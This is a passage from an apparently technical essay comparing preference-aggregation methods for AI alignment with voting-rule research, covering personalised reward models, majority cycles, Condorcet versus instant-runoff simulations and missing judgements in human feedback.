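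The gain disappeared on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, where accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. This may be because the dataset's creators gave labellers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed often enough with the researchers' own answers. The image data also contained little disagreement before filtering. Of the 12,487 training pairs judged by more than one person, people agreed on 94%. *PAL* argues that strict rubrics remove differences in taste, which is plausible. But the model failed to predict about 40% of the choices between summaries, and some of these may reflect tastes it could not represent.

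### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study aggregation when every reward is linear. Each response c has a known feature vector x_c, and each voter ranks responses by a private parameter vector θ:

reward of response c = θ · x_c

The aggregation rule must also return a ranking that some single θ can produce. Linear social choice adds this condition to ordinary voting because a reward model has to score new responses from their features and can't set each score independently.

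They test rules against two requirements. Pareto optimality says that if every voter prefers a to b, the result must rank a above b. Pairwise majority consistency says that if some linear ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return it. Standard reward modelling chooses the θ that minimises

total loss = sum over ordered pairs (a, b) of [number preferring a to b] × ln(1 + exp(reward of b − reward of a))

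This rule can reverse a unanimous preference because it fits the same θ to every pair, and reversing one pair may reduce the loss on others. Ge and colleagues prove that it can also violate pairwise majority consistency, and that a wide class of other convex losses leads to both failures. Switching to majorities solves only part of the problem, because any linear rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can also reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues construct a variant of Copeland's rule that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

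These proofs show what can happen but not how often it happens with real features. They still expose a gap in testbeds that treat responses as abstract alternatives. On such a testbed, Borda can return any ranking and always respects a unanimous preference, but the reward model that approximates Borda in practice may be unable to produce some rankings and may violate a unanimous preference.

### Looking for individual tastes

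Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for linear differences between users in both invented and human data. They took embeddings from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and gave each user the reward

reward of response y to user u = e(prompt, y) · (v + d_u)

Here e is the embedding, v is a direction that everyone shares, and d_u is user u's departure from it. The method learns K basis directions from the data, and v and each d_u are combinations of them. Setting every d_u to zero gives all users the same preferences, and the resulting drop in accuracy on new choices measures how much the user-specific terms contribute.

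The researchers first gave simulated users known tastes to check that the method could find those tastes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one high and one low on each of ten traits. Each of the 60 simulated users liked a few traits and disliked a few others, and all of them judged responses from the same pool. If each user had instead judged responses written specially for them, as in PERSONA, a model could have learned to spot those responses without learning anyone's taste.

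On these users, a single direction predicted 52.2% of new choices, barely better than chance, while each user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, predictions were about 40 percentage points less accurate with another user's direction than with the user's own. In a separate test, however, the method matched only about half of the users more closely to their own planted taste than to anyone else's.

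They then applied the method to two human datasets. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries, and the main analysis used 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. PRISM supplied 1,029 users with far fewer comparisons each. In both datasets, a user's own direction predicted their new choices no better than another user's direction did.

On Community Alignment, the full model predicted 67% of choices, 3 points more than the original reward model. The shared direction accounted for the entire gain, and removing the individual terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This held when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the individual terms small, and when they kept only users with at least 200 comparisons. For new users, learning an individual term from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1 point compared with the shared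 direction alone, and learning it from 50 comparisons still gave no gain.

One explanation is that PRISM has too little data per person. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues used its real embeddings but injected an artificial preference, with two groups wanting opposite things. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. That is enough data to find a strong, simple division, but it might not be enough to find weak or complicated preferences, which the researchers say their result does not rule out.

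The result is also relevant to ideal points, although the method fits linear scores. If people's ideal points differed within this embedding space, their scores would differ linearly, and the individual terms should have picked that up. This argument does not apply to *PAL*, which learns a new space, but *PAL* also found almost nothing on human summaries.

| Population | One shared taste | Separate tastes |
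|---|---|---|
| *PAL*, filtered images (planted) | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| *PAL*, human judgements of summaries | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, simulated users (planted) | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 67% | 67% |

In both pairs of rows, modelling separate tastes appears to help a lot with a synthetic population but hardly at all with a human dataset. Developers who relied on the synthetic results would have adopted a more complicated method for little benefit, at least on these human datasets.

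A bug can also produce apparent evidence of individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, LoRe, and found an error in LoRe's published code. The code formatted rejected responses as lists and preferred responses as ordinary text, so a model could identify the preferred response from the brackets. After they corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy on new choices fell from about 98% to 59%.

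### Reward factorisation and its role-played users

A more optimistic result comes from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They also assume a linear form, in which a user's reward is a weighted sum of J base reward functions learned from data:

reward of response y to user i = λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(y)

For a new user, the method only has to estimate the weights λ, and it chooses its questions to do so quickly. With fewer than ten answers per user, it distinguished preferred from rejected responses clearly better than a single reward model did.

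Language models supplied the preferences in both datasets behind that finding. In the first, they role-played 84 users, each with two traits, such as liking short answers or liking formal ones. The second used PRISM's prompts and responses but replaced the human judgements with 50 simulated preferences per prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues could not use the original judgements because different PRISM participants rarely judged the same responses.

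On the 84 role-played users, responses personalised by reward factorisation beat the starting model's 85% of the time after 20 answers, compared with 61% for *PAL*. This is weak evidence that linear scores describe people better than distances do, because a role-played user who wants shorter or more formal answers resembles a person with a linear score more than one with an ideal length.

The study's 28 human volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The method learned from the first 15. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version personalised for the volunteer. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), although the base functions came from role-played users.

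This could mean that real tastes vary in the same ways as the invented ones, or that most people like the kinds of changes the method makes. Giving volunteers some answers personalised for someone else would distinguish between these explanations. Eldagla and colleagues did something similar by testing each user with another user's direction. If the first explanation is right, individual tastes may appear mainly when the answers differ sharply in style.

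### How many dimensions, and how much is shared

Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base functions on the relabelled PRISM data, but language models supplied those judgements, so the figure does not estimate the number of dimensions in human taste. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues improved on the original reward model as much with one basis direction as with 20. Human data so far therefore support one shared direction, but do not reliably establish how many individual directions there are.

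A simulated population with many named tastes may contain much less variety than their number suggests. Eldagla and colleagues built a library of eleven concepts, including helpfulness, factuality and creativity, and found that they amounted to about 3.5 independent directions in the embedding space. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. A concept's direction also depended on which language model had written the example texts. For "repetition", the directions from two models had a cosine similarity of −0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

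It is also unclear how much of human taste is shared. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted each separately. The two shared directions gave new pairs scores that correlated at 0.92, but the shared direction still mispredicted about a third of choices. Some of these errors may reflect stable personal taste, and others inattention or a near-tie. Researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions again to tell these apart.

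The shared taste also varies between datasets. The direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, less than the original reward model's 63.6%. The datasets have different participants, prompts and responses, so this does not show that the two groups disagree.

If shared taste dominates, a realistic spatial testbed needs a large quality term q(x) and users' ideal points that lie close together. Most aggregation methods would then pick similar responses. Testbeds that spread users widely and leave out quality, as the simplest spatial models do, would exaggerate the differences between the methods.

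### Majority cycles as a test

Looking for majority cycles is a way to test for spatial structure without fitting a model. In 1967, Charles Plott showed that such cycles can't occur in a symmetric spatial electorate. Darlington (2018) explains in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* that when voters are spread symmetrically around a centre, any candidate beats any other who is further from it, so the collective ranking follows distance from the centre.

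An absence of majority cycles can't show that people judge responses by distance. By the algebra above, how a voter with ideal point p ranks x and y depends on p · (x − y) plus a term that is the same for everyone. If the ideal points are symmetric around a centre, the median voter on every pair agrees with a voter at the centre. The majority therefore always agrees with that voter's ranking, which has no cycle. The same argument works for linear scores with symmetric weights, and for distance combined with a quality term that all voters share.

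Majority preferences can form a cycle in a spatial electorate without symmetry. Darlington places candidates A, B and C at (1, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 1), and three voters at (2, 2), (3, 6) and (7, 3). The first voter ranks them A, C, B, the second B, A, C and the third C, B, A. B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by two votes to one. Cycles can also come from small samples of voters or from voters misjudging where candidates stand, while large differences in quality that voters agree on tend to prevent them. Frequent cycles would therefore be evidence against a model with a single symmetric cloud of annotators and a strong shared taste, but not against spatial models in general.

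### Are cycles almost certain?

For alignment, cycles matter beyond their use as a test. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no cycle. They also prove that under impartial culture, with at least three labellers and n responses,

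chance of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the responses multiply. They take this as an argument for training on pairwise preferences directly instead of through a reward model.

The chance of a cycle rises fast with the number of responses because each separate group of three can form one. With very many voters, three options form a cycle 8.8% of the time under impartial culture. A hundred responses contain 33 separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle. The probability that none of them has one is 0.912 to the power of 33, or about 5%.

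Impartial culture is unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which each labeller builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, and responses with larger weights tend to come up earlier. The same kind of bound holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but its constants depend on the number of labellers. This dependence matters because all the labellers draw from the same weights. If the weights differ, a large enough panel will prefer the response with the larger weight in every pair, and there will be no cycle. The theorem shows that a small panel judging many responses will almost certainly produce a cycle, but it does not show that the population behind the panel has cyclic preferences.

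### Counts in elections and rankings

Real elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counts Condorcet winners in several collections of ranked ballots. The last column of the table gives the chance of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture with very many voters, taken from *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020). The comparison is rough because that chance is based on the average number of options in each collection.

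| Data | Contests | Average options | With a Condorcet winner | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked elections | 538 | 5 | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 98.7% | 63.1% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 100% | 68.5% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 (polls with a winner) | 73.6% | 54.6% |

The internet polls look more like feedback on AI responses, because they have many options and few voters (33 on average in the polls with a winner). But a small poll may lack a Condorcet winner because two leading options tie, rather than because of a cycle. Boehmer and Schaar counted some of these ties separately in their collection, where 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to some other, so these elections must contain a cycle. City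 rankings were the extreme case, with a Condorcet winner in only 37% of elections and an unbeaten option that tied in another 28%.

These counts can also miss cycles, because one option may beat all the others while three of the losers form a cycle. Such a cycle matters for a reward model, though it hardly matters in an election for one office.

When cycles occur in elections, they often depend on a few votes. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick head to head by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had ranked those two the other way round, there would have been no cycle.

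### The missing counts for human feedback

Comparable counts for human feedback on AI responses are very hard to find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive but gives no frequency. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) test their methods on cycles constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Both select responses that form a cycle when the criterion varies between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on truthfulness. Such data can show whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often people's majority preferences would form one.

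The way researchers collect feedback makes cycles hard to count. Finding a cycle requires majorities on all three pairs of the same three responses, but most datasets have only one person's judgement of each pair. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, ranks language models by pooling comparisons across different conversations, so a cycle among models could arise because each pair of models was compared on different prompts.

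Asking a few people about each pair would not solve the problem, because chance produces many cycles. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, so there is no true cycle. If a different group of five people judges each pair, the observed majorities will form a cycle about 22% of the time. With 101 people per pair, a cycle still appears about 4% of the time, which is more often than US or Scottish elections lack a Condorcet winner.

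Cycles are less common when the same people judge all three pairs. If the three options are equally popular and a different group judges each pair, a quarter of the results will be cycles, compared with the 8.8% given above when the same voters rank all three. Harrison-Trainor explains that each ballot is an ordered list, which makes the majority result more likely to be ordered too.

Unreliable answers add to the uncertainty. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That result comes from ratings, not pairwise choices, but unreliable answers could also distort counts of preference cycles, because identifying a cycle among three responses requires all three pairwise majorities to be reliable.

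Filling the gaps with a fitted Bradley-Terry model would hide any cycles in the real majority preferences, because the model gives each response a single score and so its predicted majorities can never form a cycle. A mixture of several such models can produce cycles, but their frequency would then depend on the mixture the researcher chose. To measure cycles directly, researchers would need to have a few hundred people rank the same small set of responses, and repeat this for many prompts.

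## Whether comparisons of voting rules survive realistic ballots

Most simulated voters rank every option, but many real voters don't. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 35% of voters typically name only one candidate in US ranked elections with three candidates and no dominant favourite. A dispute about American election reform, between supporters of instant runoff and supporters of Condorcet methods, shows how much a comparison of voting rules can depend on such ballots. Condorcet methods elect the candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, whenever there is one.

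### An election in Alaska

In 2022, Alaska used instant runoff in a special election for its seat in the US House. From left to right, the candidates were Mary Peltola, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, report these ballots:

| First choice | Second: Peltola | Second: Begich | Second: Palin | No second choice | Total |
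|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | – | 47,419 | 4,647 | 23,733 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 3,659 | 34,078 | – | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Begich | 15,478 | – | 27,070 | 11,262 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. Head to head, however, Begich beat Palin by 101,229 to 63,621 and Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458. A Condorcet method would therefore have elected Begich, the centrist of the three.

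In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) asked what would happen if every state adopted instant runoff, which reformers promote as a remedy for polarisation. Atkinson told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) that the reformers' claims often contradicted what voting researchers had known for decades.

### Why the centre gets squeezed

*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) sets out the theory in a small spatial model. Half the voters are to the left of zero and half are to the right. There are three candidates. M, a moderate, is at zero, while L and R each take the position of a voter drawn at random from the left and right respectively. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. M would beat either rival head to head because the median voter prefers M, so under instant runoff M loses only if eliminated in the first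 round.

A voter on the right prefers M to R if they are less than halfway from zero to R. If F(t) is the share of right-hand voters within a distance t of zero, then

M's expected share of right-hand voters = average of F(R/2) over all possible positions of R

When voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, this comes to 25%, and the same holds on the left. L and R can then expect 37.5% of all first choices each, so M is at risk of coming last. If half of the voters within 0.5 of zero move beyond 0.5 on their own side, M's expected share drops to about 16%. If instead half of those between 0.5 and 0.75 on each side move beyond 0.75, it rises to about 27%, because the rival candidates become more extreme while the voters near the middle stay where they are. Polarisation therefore hurts the moderate when it reduces the number of voters near the centre, which Atkinson and Ganz think has been happening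 in the United States.

Atkinson and colleagues applied this to actual states using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed each state's voters on a line by party identification, from strong Democrat to strong Republican. In each of 100,000 simulated elections per state, four randomly chosen voters became the candidates, and all 100,000 voters ranked all four by distance. In most states, the instant-runoff winner was on average much further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner. The difference was largest in the most polarised states.

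Part of this result was certain in advance. When all voters rank every candidate by distance on a line, the Condorcet winner is always the candidate nearest the median voter. No rule can choose a closer candidate, so the simulation could only show how much worse instant runoff does.

### Making the ballots more realistic

McCune and colleagues rebuilt the model to test whether the difference would persist. They kept the same survey but switched to a question that asks people to place themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, because someone on the far left may not call themselves a strong Democrat. The answers tend to form three camps: liberal, middle of the road and conservative. To create a more polarised version with two camps, they moved middle-of-the-road voters who leaned towards a party to that party's side.

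For each state, type of electorate and set of voting behaviours, they ran 100,000 elections with three candidates and 100,000 with four. Each election had 100,001 voters. They started from ideal conditions, with full turnout, complete ballots and perfect knowledge of the candidates, and then changed one thing at a time:

- *Distant candidates left unranked.* Voters rank only candidates within 0.37 of themselves when there are three, or within 0.26 when there are four. These cut-offs make the share of single-candidate ballots roughly match the medians in real US elections, 35% and 34%.
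- *Ballots cut short at random.* The same shares of voters name one candidate, but chance decides which voters they are. With four candidates, another 20% name two.
- *Abstention.* People vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them, which is about one step on the survey scale. Turnout in three-candidate elections is then generally 60–70%, as in the 2024 presidential election.
- *Noise.* Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by a random amount of up to 0.14 in either direction. McCune and colleagues say plainly that this figure has no empirical basis.

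They also ran a version that combined unranked distant candidates, abstention and noise, which they labelled "most realistic" without claiming to know that it is.

### What happened to the gap

In Alaska, with two camps and four candidates under ideal conditions, the instant-runoff winner was on average 0.132 from the median voter, and the Condorcet winner 0.097. The instant-runoff winner's average distance was thus 36.1% larger, in line with the earlier study. The table gives averages for the same kind of election over all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

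| Voting behaviour | Condorcet winner's distance | Instant-runoff winner's distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Ballots cut short at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Distant candidates unranked | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| "Most realistic" | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Noise altered about 55% of the ballots but hardly affected the gap between the Condorcet and instant-runoff winners. Leaving distant candidates unranked nearly eliminated the gap by making the Condorcet winner more extreme, while the instant-runoff winner barely moved.

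A small example shows why. Suppose that 42 voters are at −0.4, 20 at 0 and 38 at 0.4, and that candidates L, C and R stand at −0.3, 0 and 0.35. With complete ballots, C beats L by 58 to 42 and R by 62 to 38. Under instant runoff, C goes out with 20 first choices and L beats R by 62 to 38. Now let voters leave out anyone more than 0.37 away. The voters at each end rank only their own side's candidate, so those at 0.4 no longer help C against L, and those at −0.4 no longer help C against R. C loses to L by 42 to 20 and to R by 38 to 20. L becomes the Condorcet winner, and instant runoff still elects L. (Far more voters name a single candidate here than in real elections, which exaggerates the effect.)

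This came close to happening in Alaska. Begich's lead over Peltola depended on the 34,078 Palin voters who ranked him second. If about 8,500 of them had ranked only Palin, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. The official result would have been the same, because Palin reached the final round and her supporters' second choices did not count. Palin did ask her supporters to rank only her, and 36% of them did.

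The gap nearly disappears mainly when there are four candidates. With three candidates and two camps, the average gap starts at 16% and is still 10% when voters leave distant candidates unranked. The gap also varies by state. In Alaska, with four candidates, it falls to 9% when voters leave distant candidates unranked but is 23% in the "most realistic" version, so the original argument still largely holds in the state that prompted it.

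For Michigan, McCune and colleagues give two different starting values for the gap in their text, 41% and 32.2%. Their tables support 41%, since the average distances are 0.189 and 0.134. The gap falls to zero when voters leave distant candidates unranked and to 8% in the "most realistic" version. The mistake affects only the size of the second fall, which is about 81%, not the reported 75.5%.

Realistic ballots also changed which rule came out best. Under ideal conditions with two camps and four candidates, the order from nearest the median to furthest was Condorcet, Bucklin, Borda, instant runoff and plurality. In the "most realistic" version, it was Bucklin, Borda, Condorcet, instant runoff and plurality. Bucklin came closest in 29 states, Borda in 21 (counting the District of Columbia as a state), instant runoff in Vermont, and Condorcet in none. The gap between the best and worst rules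 also shrank by more than half, from 0.096 to 0.040. The ideal model was therefore a safe basis for rejecting plurality, but not for choosing among the alternatives.

### A comparison of models with models

These results don't show that Condorcet methods fail to elect moderates. McCune and colleagues compared two sets of simulated voters, and their realistic ballots match real ones only in a few totals. They matched how many voters name a single candidate but had no data on why voters do so, and the gap is 3% or 18% depending on the reason they assumed. The distance cut-off is also open to doubt because, as they point out, a voter at −0.5 facing candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 may well rank the one at 0.2 second to keep out the one at 0.4. Voters might also rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, though McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this.

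Rules with similar average distances can also elect different candidates. In four-candidate elections in Michigan with three camps and "most realistic" voters, the two rules' winners were about equally moderate on average, but the rules elected different people roughly 35% of the time.

Real ballots don't record anyone's position, so they can't settle the argument about moderation. They do show that the rules pick different winners far less often than in that simulation. In a collection of 331 US elections, McCune and Wilson found only two single-seat contests in which the Condorcet winner lost under instant runoff: the Alaskan one and the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The other contests were not all landslides, since in 206 of the 331 elections no candidate had a majority of first choices even when only three remained.

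How the simulations choose candidates may explain much of this difference, though neither study tests this. Both draw candidates at random from the electorate, so a typical election has several similarly strong candidates spread along the line. Real candidates decide whether to run, and parties, money and reputation make some much stronger than others, so a simulation with more realistic ballots can still have an unrealistic set of candidates.

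### Can instant runoff elect the weakest candidate?

Two other studies each examined one question using random models, spatial models and real ballots, which tests the generators more directly. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) asked how often instant runoff elects the weakest of three candidates. They used several definitions of weakness, including the lowest Borda score, the most last-place rankings, and last place under Bucklin. When no candidate has a first-choice majority, the Bucklin loser is usually the candidate with the fewest first and second choices combined.

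The real ballots came from 325 elections in Australia, 1,128 in Scotland and 401 in the United States. Most of these elections had more than three candidates, so McCune and Wilson ran instant runoff until three were left. For the Scottish elections, which mostly fill several seats, they also made a version with one candidate per party. They filled in the short ballots in the same proportions as the full ones. For example, if 60% of the voters who ranked A first and gave a second choice chose B, they added B as the second choice on 60% of the ballots naming only A.

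The table shows how often instant runoff elected each kind of weak candidate. "Two camps" means two clusters of voters, of equal size unless marked 60/40.

| Source of ballots | Lowest Borda score | Bucklin loser | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Line, one cluster | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Line, two camps | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |
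| Plane, one cluster | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Plane, two camps on one axis | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Plane, two camps on one axis (60/40) | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Plane, two camps on both axes | 12.1% | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| *Australia* | 0.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| *Scotland, one candidate per party* | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| *United States* | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

For Australia and Scotland, the model with the smallest total difference across the three columns is a plane with two equal camps on one axis. For the United States, it is the 60/40 version. McCune and Wilson do not say which model fits best, and some of the real counts are tiny. The American count for the lowest Borda score, for instance, is one election.

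The zeros for voters on a line follow from the geometry. The middle candidate is nobody's last choice, so the two candidates at the ends share all the last places, and the one with more is last for over half of the voters. That candidate loses both head-to-head contests, so instant runoff never elects them. A researcher who used a one-dimensional testbed would conclude that this failure is impossible, although it occurred in 19 of the 325 Australian elections once the ballots were complete.

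### The treatment of missing ranks

The way McCune and Wilson completed the ballots made a large difference. Instant runoff elected the Bucklin loser 11 times on the completed Australian ballots but never on the ballots as cast. In the United States, it did so nine times on the completed ballots and twice on the ballots as cast. The map of elections also uses ballots with missing ranks filled in, though by a different method, so a "real" data set can contain a good deal of modelling.

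Analysing the ballots as cast also requires assumptions. When a ballot names only A, a Borda count may give B and C no points, half a point or one point each. In the full Scottish data, instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 10, 4 or 57 elections, depending on that choice.

A 2021 Minneapolis council election shows how this happens. Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab in the final round by 4,056 votes to 4,037, after Cam Gordon was eliminated. The race was so close that which of the three has the lowest Borda score depends on how many points unranked candidates get: Worlobah if they get none, Gordon if they get half a point, and Arab if they get one. The ballots also contain a majority cycle, in which Arab beats Gordon, Gordon beats Worlobah and Worlobah beats Arab.

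In the simulations, short ballots raised one measure of failure and lowered another. McCune and Wilson had a random 35% of voters name only one candidate. With two camps on both axes, instant runoff then elected the candidate with the lowest total utility in 21.2% of elections, up from 2.7%. But it elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 0.3%, down from 12.1%, when unranked candidates got half a point. Condorcet methods also elected the lowest-utility candidate more often when some ballots were short, at about the same rate as instant runoff, which fits the finding about moderation.

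### Winning both parts and losing the whole

McCune and Wilson (2025) studied the reinforcement paradox, in which a candidate wins in each of two groups of voters but loses when officials count all the ballots together. For example, there are hundreds of ways to divide Alaska's legislative districts into two groups so that Begich wins both under instant runoff. McCune and Wilson counted an election as susceptible if any division of its ballots, however artificial, would let a losing candidate win both parts.

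They tested this for the runner-up and the candidate eliminated first. They used two sets of real elections, one of 132 that had exactly three candidates and one of 416 that includes contests reduced to three.

| Source of ballots | Either loser | Runner-up | First out | Both losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 24.9% | 22.0% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
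| Line, one cluster | 16.6% | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| Line, two camps | 16.7% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| Line, two camps (60/40) | 11.5% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| *132 three-candidate elections* | 14.4% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| *All 416 elections* | 24.8% | 24.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Impartial anonymous culture matched the full set of 416 most closely, although it has no spatial structure. For the 132 elections, a related model that produces more lopsided results did best. The spatial models underestimated how often at least one kind of paradox occurs, but they were all one-dimensional, so this doesn't count against spatial models with more dimensions.

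In the real elections, whenever the candidate eliminated first could have won both parts of a divided electorate, so could the runner-up. No model reproduced this pattern, and in models that place voters and candidates on a line, the two possibilities almost never occur together. McCune and Wilson suggest that real runners-up are much stronger than the candidates eliminated first. If so, this is another sign that the generators make the contenders too evenly matched.

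The frequency of the paradox depends even more on how it is defined than on the generator. If both parts of the electorate must consist of whole voting precincts, only 3% of the 304 elections with the necessary data are susceptible. Plassmann and Tideman drew two separate electorates from their calibrated spatial model, merged them, and found the paradox in about 0.02% of cases.

The best generator thus depends on the question. Impartial anonymous culture predicts well how often ballots can be divided against the winner, but under it, instant runoff elects the candidate with the most last places more than twice as often as it does with the completed American ballots. Placing voters on a plane in two unequal camps gives a rate close to that of the American ballots.

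### Missing judgements in human feedback

Feedback on chatbot answers is far less complete than any ballot in these studies, because each annotator judges only a few of the possible responses. Applying the election results to this feedback is an inference. A voter who names only one candidate has still ranked that candidate above all the others, but an annotator who never saw a response has expressed no view of it. The percentages above therefore don't apply to feedback, though the reason that Condorcet winners became more extreme may still apply.

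Whether voters compared two candidates depended on what they thought of them. Suppose the 100 voters in the small example are annotators, and L, C and R are responses to one prompt. If everyone judges all three pairs, there are 300 judgements, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks C first, L second and R third. Now suppose annotators skip a pair when they dislike both responses. The 42 who prefer L skip C against R, and the 38 who prefer R skip L against C, which removes 80 judgements. The same model now ranks L first, R second and C last. If 80 judgements had gone missing at random, C would very probably still have come first.

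Uneven sampling of pairs does limited damage only if the same mix of people judges every pair. In the example, each pair has a different mix of judges, and the people missing from C's comparisons would have preferred C.

How often this happens depends on how developers collect the data. If they assign pairs to annotators at random and require an answer, missing judgements mostly add uncertainty. The danger is greater when annotators can skip pairs or choose their own subjects. In PRISM, people judged answers in conversations they had started themselves, so the people who judged an answer about abortion were those who had wanted to discuss it. Removing annotators who disagree with the researchers, as AlpacaFarm did, also creates gaps that depend on opinion.

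Simulated annotators can hide the problem because they judge whatever researchers show them. In the experiment by Chooi and colleagues, the samples were random and every persona in a sample ranked every statement in it. The experiment therefore tested how the rules perform on small samples, but not on selective ones.

Researchers with complete rankings from real people could easily test the effect of selective gaps. They would delete the same number of judgements in several patterns, such as at random, by subject, or wherever a person dislikes both responses, and run the aggregation methods on the rest. McCune and colleagues used a similar design with simulated voters. Their two ways of shortening ballots produced similar shares of single-candidate ballots, but the difference between the voting rules was 18% when the voters who left candidates out were chosen at random and 3% when they were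 chosen by distance.

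## Whether errors about individuals cancel in the collective result

Simulators get many individual choices wrong, but mistakes in opposite directions may offset each other in the collective result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper on language models that stand in for people, defines a digital representative as a simulated person who can replace the real one in a collective procedure and yield equivalent outcomes. Whether mistakes cancel depends on which people the simulator gets wrong and on the aggregation method.

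### When mistakes cancel

Suppose that a share s of a population prefers response A to response B, and that a simulator matches each person's choice with probability p, independently of the others. A's simulated supporters are the real supporters it gets right plus the supporters of B it gets wrong:

simulated share = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(s − 1/2)

If 60% of people prefer A and the simulation predicts each person's preference correctly with probability p = 0.7, A's simulated share is 54% on average. A still leads, but by 8 points instead of 20. In a group of 100 people, the simulation would give B the majority about 16% of the time. In a group of 1,000, this would happen well under 1% of the time.

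If p is the same for every pair of responses, all the margins shrink by the same factor. In a large population, the Condorcet winner stays the same, and so does the Borda order, because a Borda score is a sum of pairwise shares. Only conclusions that depend on the size of a margin go wrong, such as whether a response has two-thirds support.

Unequal accuracy is more harmful. Suppose that 55% prefer A, and that the simulator matches them with probability 0.6 but matches the 45% who prefer B with probability 0.9:

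simulated share of A = 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375

B now wins easily, even though this simulator gets 73.5% of individual choices right, more than the 70% in the first example. Its mistakes move 22% of the population from A to B and only 4.5% from B to A, so a larger population makes the wrong result more certain.

Human errors can also lean in one direction. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, annotator inconsistency was negatively correlated with average harm rating (−0.65).

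### Mistakes about neighbouring options

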